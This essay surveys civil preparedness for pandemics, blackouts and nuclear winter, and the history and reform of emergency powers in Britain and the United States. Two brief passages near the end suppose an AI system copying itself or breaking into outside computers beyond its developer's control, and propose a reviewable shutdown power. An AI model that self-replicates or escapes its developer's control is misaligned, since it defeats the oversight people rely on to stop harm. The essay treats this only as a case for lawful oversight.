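Sweden sent its households a war booklet in 1943 and revived the idea in 2018. The 2024 edition, *In Case of Crisis or War*, asks people to prepare to manage for a week with their own water, food, cash, battery radio and a way to keep warm. The state has also begun to rebuild its own stocks. For 2026 to 2028 it budgeted about 575 million kronor for grain reserves, starting in the north, which grows little grain.

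The European Commission published its Preparedness Union Strategy, which lists 30 actions, in March 2025 and a stockpiling strategy in July. The Commission wants people to be able to cope alone for at least 72 hours. National governments remain responsible for civil protection, so the Commission can coordinate and pay for some shared reserves but can't require anyone to store water. In January 2026, the Dutch government finished delivering a preparedness booklet to more than 8 million homes. Sweden renamed its contingencies agency that month to include civil defence in the title.

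Unlike *Protect and Survive*, these booklets mostly give advice about power cuts, storms and cyberattacks, which householders are likely to experience, so people can find out whether the advice works. Governments can easily count the booklets they deliver, but they know much less about how many households have stored the recommended water.

### Three hard tests

In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) examine catastrophic risks to New Zealand, which few people expect to be bombed. They criticise a government briefing for concentrating on familiar local hazards and leaving out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and giant eruptions abroad. They argue that the country is most vulnerable to a loss of trade, because nearly every global catastrophe would cause one and outside help might not come.

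In a severe pandemic, two weeks' food would let a family stay at home during the worst of a wave, but essential workers would still have to run the water supply and deliver food. If 10 million of them each used one disposable respirator a day, they would need 2 billion in 200 days. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters cost perhaps $30 each, so a government could stockpile one for each worker for about $300 million. Large public shelters would spread infection. London's crowded shelters escaped epidemics in 1940, but the government's chief medical officer attributed this largely to the evacuation of children. For an island, Boyd and Wilson recommend planning to close the border and eliminate the disease, and sharing vaccine production with Australia.

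**Loss of power and communications.** On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, in many places for ten hours or more. Mobile networks gradually failed as their batteries ran down, card payments stopped working, and people queued for radios and candles. A household with the Swedish kit would have suffered little. But emergency equipment can kill people who don't know how to use it. Three members of a family in Galicia died, apparently from a generator's fumes. A severe solar storm might cause a blackout lasting weeks, which would be more serious because pumps, pharmacies and lorries would stop. Boyd and Wilson want a way to pay offline, fuel set aside for essential users, and tools that work without electricity.

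After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the earth for years, causing crops to fail. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people might starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Other scientists think less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Nobody can settle this by experiment, but even a much smaller loss of crops would end most trade in food.

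Stored grain alone can't feed the world through several dark years. A person needs the calories in about 220 kilograms of grain a year, so 8 billion people would need almost 1.8 billion tonnes. The world's grain stocks, just over 800 million tonnes, would last less than six months even if governments shared them perfectly, and China holds a large part of them. Finland's reserve could feed the country through one failed harvest, but not through several dark years.

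New Zealand exports far more food than its people eat. In earlier work, Wilson and his colleagues calculated that these exports could feed the population about one and a half times over even if a severe nuclear winter cut production by 61 per cent. But farmers need diesel to harvest crops and lorries to move them, and New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022. Boyd and Wilson therefore suggest minimum fuel reserves for farming and transport, and fuel made from canola, tallow or wood. They also want a national food strategy that covers nuclear winter. New Zealand's problem is harder than the one Britain faced with rationing in 1940, when Britain still had half its imports.

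The United Nations estimates that each dollar spent on resilience returns $15 on average. That average comes mainly from ordinary disasters such as floods and storms, so we can't use it to estimate the return on preparing for nuclear winter. Fuel reserves and local biofuel would also help if a war closed shipping lanes without cooling the climate, which is a better argument for paying for them now than the $15 average.

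### What is worth storing?

| Stock or preparation | Pandemic | Long power cut | Nuclear fallout | Years of poor harvests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' food and water at home | Useful | Essential | Essential | Little use |
| Battery radio, torch and cash | Little use | Essential | Useful | Little use |
| Reusable respirators | Essential for key workers | No use | Some use against dust | No use |
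| Private fallout cellars | No use | Little use | Essential | No use |
| Six months' grain | Useful if trade stops | Useful | Useful | Buys time |
| Farm fuel, seed and a rationing plan | Useful if trade stops | Useful | Useful | Essential |

Food and water at home are the best first purchase for most families, and two weeks' supply is a better target than the EU's 72 hours. Three days is enough for a storm when rescuers can come from the next region, but too short for fallout, isolation during an infection, or a blackout that also covers the next region. The extra eleven days' supply costs little if people buy tinned food they already eat, use the oldest first and replace what they use.

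Poor families can't easily buy ahead, just as families without gardens could not use Anderson shelters. A government that relies on household stocks should therefore pay for those who lack the money or the space, starting with the districts it expects to suffer most.

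## What did emergency powers cost, and did they end?

Emergency powers let a government act without the votes, evidence or publicity it would normally need, and many of the practices of 1939–1991 depended on them. Rationing was a small burden on everybody in Britain, but other emergency measures seriously harmed a few people, some of whom never learned what officials had done to them.

### The removal of Japanese Americans

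On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose. The order named no group. A month later Congress made it a crime to disobey the commanders. General John DeWitt, who commanded the defense of the West Coast, used these powers to remove everyone of Japanese descent. The government sent about 120,000 people, two-thirds of them American citizens, to camps and kept many of them there until 1945. None had a trial, and families often had only days to sell a farm or shop.

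American officials said they had no time to judge people of Japanese descent one by one. But Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, had estimated that only about 3 per cent were potentially dangerous and that the authorities already knew who most of them were. Britain had also shown that individual hearings were possible. In the first six months of the war, its tribunals examined about 74,000 Germans and Austrians, interned about 600 and put restrictions on some 6,700 more. But when Germany invaded France, British ministers panicked and interned about 27,000 people, including many whom the tribunals had cleared.

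A court convicted Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, for refusing to leave his home area. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three, accepting the army's word that the removal was necessary. In dissent, Justice Robert Jackson warned that the ruling would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any official who could claim an urgent need. In another case that day, the Court ruled that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal.

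The judges had relied on a misleading account. In the first version of his official report, DeWitt had written that nobody could tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones, however much time they had. War Department officials changed this to a claim that there had not been enough time, and burned the original copies, but the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found a remaining copy in 1982. A federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction the next year. A commission set up by Congress found no military necessity for the removal and blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. In 1988 Congress apologised and promised $20,000 to each survivor. About 82,000 people received it, but tens of thousands had already died.

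In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided", but in the same ruling the Court upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several countries, again largely deferring to the president on national security. The Court has therefore rejected the removal of Japanese Americans more clearly than it has rejected the deference that allowed it.

### Plutonium, iodine and secrecy

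Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that they could set safe limits for workers. The first patient was Ebb Cade, a construction worker who had broken bones in a car crash near Oak Ridge. Almost none of the 18 seem to have known what the doctors were giving them.

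Wartime secrecy made the plutonium and uranium injections possible, though no emergency law authorised them. The Atomic Energy Commission kept them secret afterwards. In April 1947, for reasons unrelated to defence, one of its officials ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in 1993, and President Clinton appointed a committee to investigate. The committee found records of nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974, many of them harmless studies with tiny doses. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of twelve people injected with plutonium or uranium.

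The weapons plants exposed far more people. In its first three years, the Hanford plant released nearly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland and reached children mainly through milk. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released about 20 curies. In December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released about 8,000 more curies to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. Residents found out in 1986, when the Energy Department published old records under public pressure. A study of about 3,400 people who had grown up nearby found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses. Critics questioned the estimates, which researchers reconstructed decades later because nobody had measured the doses at the time. Cleaning up the site will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

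People who lived downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada sued, and a trial judge found for ten of them in 1984. An appeals court reversed the ruling because American law protects the government from claims over its policy decisions. In 1990, Congress created a compensation scheme for downwind residents and uranium miners. It let the scheme lapse in June 2024, while people were still falling ill, and revived it a year later.

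### Oppenheimer and the loyalty boards

In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal employees. Officials could dismiss an employee if they found "reasonable grounds" to think him disloyal, and he often could not learn who had accused him. President Eisenhower made the test stricter in 1953. Over about nine years the government dismissed some 2,700 people, and about 12,000 resigned. Scientists also needed clearance under the Atomic Energy Act to see nuclear secrets.

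J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1954. He once had many communist friends, and in 1943 he lied to security officers about an approach from one of them. He had also opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. At his hearing, the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer used secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyer could not see, and the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against him. The commission upheld the decision four to one, a day before his clearance would have expired. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

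Soviet spying was real, so some vetting was reasonable. But the government humiliated Oppenheimer, and it never charged Theodore Hall, who had passed bomb secrets to Moscow, because the evidence against him came from decoded Soviet messages it wanted to keep secret. It also drove out Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California whom the FBI accused of having been a communist. It revoked his clearance in 1950, restricted his movements for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

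### Powers that outlived the war

Britain's Emergency Powers (Defence) Act of August 1939 let ministers make almost any regulation they thought necessary for the war. One of these regulations allowed the home secretary to detain people without trial. When a detainee asked the courts to examine the home secretary's reasons, the House of Lords refused in 1941 by four to one. The act was due to expire after a year unless Parliament renewed it. It lapsed in February 1946, but by then Parliament had passed another law that kept many of the regulations in force to manage peacetime shortages.

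Identity cards came under a separate law of September 1939 that had no fixed end date. Officials wanted them for conscription, security and rationing, but by 1950 some 39 government bodies were using them. That December a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding and asked for his card. Willcock refused and was convicted. The judges upheld his conviction on appeal but criticised the police for using a wartime law for routine checks. The government abolished the cards in February 1952, more than six years after the war ended.

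The United States was worse at ending its emergencies. In 1973 a Senate committee counted about 470 legal provisions that gave the government extra powers in an emergency. Becky Little, writing for the History Channel, lists the four emergencies it found still in force: Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, Truman's from the Korean War, and two that Nixon had declared. Few Americans under forty knew that they had lived their whole lives in a state of emergency.

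### Steel and three kinds of presidential power

The Supreme Court had already set one limit on emergency powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, relying on his general powers as president rather than on any statute. In June the Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, and he returned the mills the same day. The workers then struck for about seven weeks. Some munitions arrived late, but the front in Korea held, so the seizure was less necessary than Truman had claimed.

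Justice Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, wrote a separate opinion that lawyers still use to judge what a president may do. He sorted presidential acts by Congress's position on them.

| Congress has | The president's power is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act | At its greatest | Rationing steel under a war powers act |
| Said nothing | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | A sudden crisis that no law covers |
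| Opposed the act | At its "lowest ebb" | Seizing the mills, a power Congress had declined to give |

*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Jackson's scheme works well against a president who acts alone, but it gives less protection when Congress has passed hundreds of vague emergency laws. A president can then claim that Congress has authorised nearly anything, and the dispute is then over what an old statute means.

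### The National Emergencies Act

Congress responded to the Senate inquiry with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the four old emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that under the Act a president must announce an emergency publicly, and it ends after a year unless the president issues a notice of renewal. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature.

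The Supreme Court removed that last check in 1983, when it held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber to end an emergency against the president's wishes. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, which he had declared to get money for a wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

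The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. At least 47 were still in force on that date, and the status of another six is unclear. Casey and Wilhelm (2022) had earlier counted 40. In August 2026 Trump declared another emergency, about the electricity grid (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). He had declared a similar one in 2020, which nobody seems to have ended or renewed.

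Twenty-four of the 47 emergencies were more than ten years old. President Carter declared the oldest, over Iran, in November 1979, and Trump renewed it in November 2025. Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Few Americans notice them, and some of the sanctions are probably sensible, but a policy that lasts 46 years does not need an emergency law, because Congress has had time to pass an ordinary one.

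Presidents used to declare domestic emergencies less often. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not use the sanctions law, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Diamond finds that in the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside that law as any other president this century did in his whole time in office. Diamond's count is crude because it includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency", but the difference is large.

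An emergency declaration now unlocks about 150 legal powers, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, and no law defines an emergency. By Diamond's count, nearly 100 emergency provisions require only the declaration. One of them waives limits on spending under the Defense Production Act. Trump used that provision after declaring an energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025. His officials were also blocking wind farms at the time, which a government really short of power would be unlikely to do. Grist's *Trump vowed to stop an 'energy emergency.'* reports that the Energy Department used emergency orders to keep old coal plants open, and that one in Michigan has cost electricity customers almost $300 million on net.

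### The ruling on emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump used the sanctions law to put tariffs on most imports, citing emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not allow this. The law lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the Court found no statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Court also reasoned that none of the eight other verbs in the same clause, such as "block" and "prohibit", involves raising money. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that a tariff is an ordinary way to regulate imports, and that in 1975 an appeals court had read an earlier law this way.

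The case shows that courts can still stop a president, but slowly. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but let them continue during the appeals, so importers kept paying. The Supreme Court did not decide how importers would get refunds. Trump then imposed new tariffs under a trade law that limits them to 15 per cent and 150 days.

The judges decided what the sanctions law permits but did not rule on the emergency itself. A month after the ruling, Trump renewed the emergency over the trade deficit for another year. Courts often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question, so a president who invokes a statute with broad enough wording may face no effective check.

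### Does catastrophic risk justify standing powers?

Some writers think future dangers will require stronger emergency powers that are always available. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a discovery that would let a small group destroy a city. Constant surveillance and very fast police action might then be the only way to prevent disaster. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators know too little and move too slowly to improve on the executive's decisions in an emergency. A government can't wait for a debate while a pathogen is spreading or an AI system is copying itself.

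But such powers could themselves cause a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a worldwide totalitarian government might last indefinitely, partly because new technology would help it find opponents, and Bostrom accepts that his surveillance system would carry this risk. Standing powers also pass to every later leader. If one president in twenty would seriously abuse a power, the chance that at least one of the next ten would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

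The need for speed can justify emergency powers in the first days of a crisis, but it justifies very little after that. On 11 September 2001, aviation officials used their ordinary authority over air traffic to order about 4,500 aircraft to land, and flights began again two days later. President Bush declared a national emergency over the attacks on 14 September, and President Trump renewed it in August 2025. The landing order was more urgent than the declaration, and it was easier to end because it did one thing for an obvious reason. Roosevelt signed his exclusion order ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, and the removal of Japanese Americans took months, so hearings would have delayed the army very little.

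### Writing a safer emergency law

A safer law would name the event that triggers each power. "A contagious disease that has killed people in two states" is harder to apply to unrelated situations than "an unusual and extraordinary threat". The law would also allow only measures that deal with that event, so that an energy shortage could not justify blocking new sources of energy.

The powers should end unless the legislature votes to keep them. The 1976 act instead lets a president renew an emergency alone and requires a two-thirds vote in Congress to stop him. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) calls on Congress to begin tightening the rules. He and Joshua Braver propose short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). In their chapter,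 summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), they call many existing powers "near-blank checks". Bruce Ackerman, a law professor, goes further and would require a larger majority at each renewal, rising to 80 per cent. This would stop a bare majority from keeping an emergency going for years, but a minority could also end powers that a long pandemic still required.

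Expiry dates limit emergency powers only if legislators use them. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers lapsed. But ministers imposed the lockdowns in England under a 1984 public health law, often before Parliament voted on the rules. As in 1945, a second law made the first one's time limit less important.

Reviewers need to see the original evidence. Neither the judges in *Korematsu* nor Oppenheimer's lawyer saw it. Diamond suggests that judges should hold evidentiary hearings and look for false pretexts when a government repeatedly declares doubtful emergencies. Someone should also check how officials use a power day by day. British prosecutors reviewed more than 200 charges that police had brought under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were wrong.

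The law should provide for compensation from the start and keep it available as long as anyone harmed is alive. A payment 46 years later did nothing for a farmer who had sold his land in a week and died in 1960. Having to pay promptly for the harm it causes also gives a ministry a reason to check whether everyone it plans to detain or quarantine is a danger.

Finally, officials should have to publish what they did by a fixed date, unless an independent body agrees that a particular detail is still dangerous. The public waited 39 years to see DeWitt's original report, 37 to learn of the radioactive release at Hanford and 48 to learn the names of people injected with plutonium. None of these secrets would have helped an enemy build a bomb. The emergency orders that American presidents keep ready for signature are a good place to start, because Congress could read them before anyone uses them.

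A power to shut down a dangerous AI system could follow the same rules. The trigger might be evidence that the system had broken into outside computers or that its developer had lost control of it. An official could order a shutdown at once, but the order would lapse after fourteen days unless a judge with independent technical advice reviewed the evidence and extended the order. The government would publish its reasons within a year and compensate the company if the alarm proved false. The law would not let a minister force a company to change its products, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic in 2026, because a contract dispute would not trigger the power.
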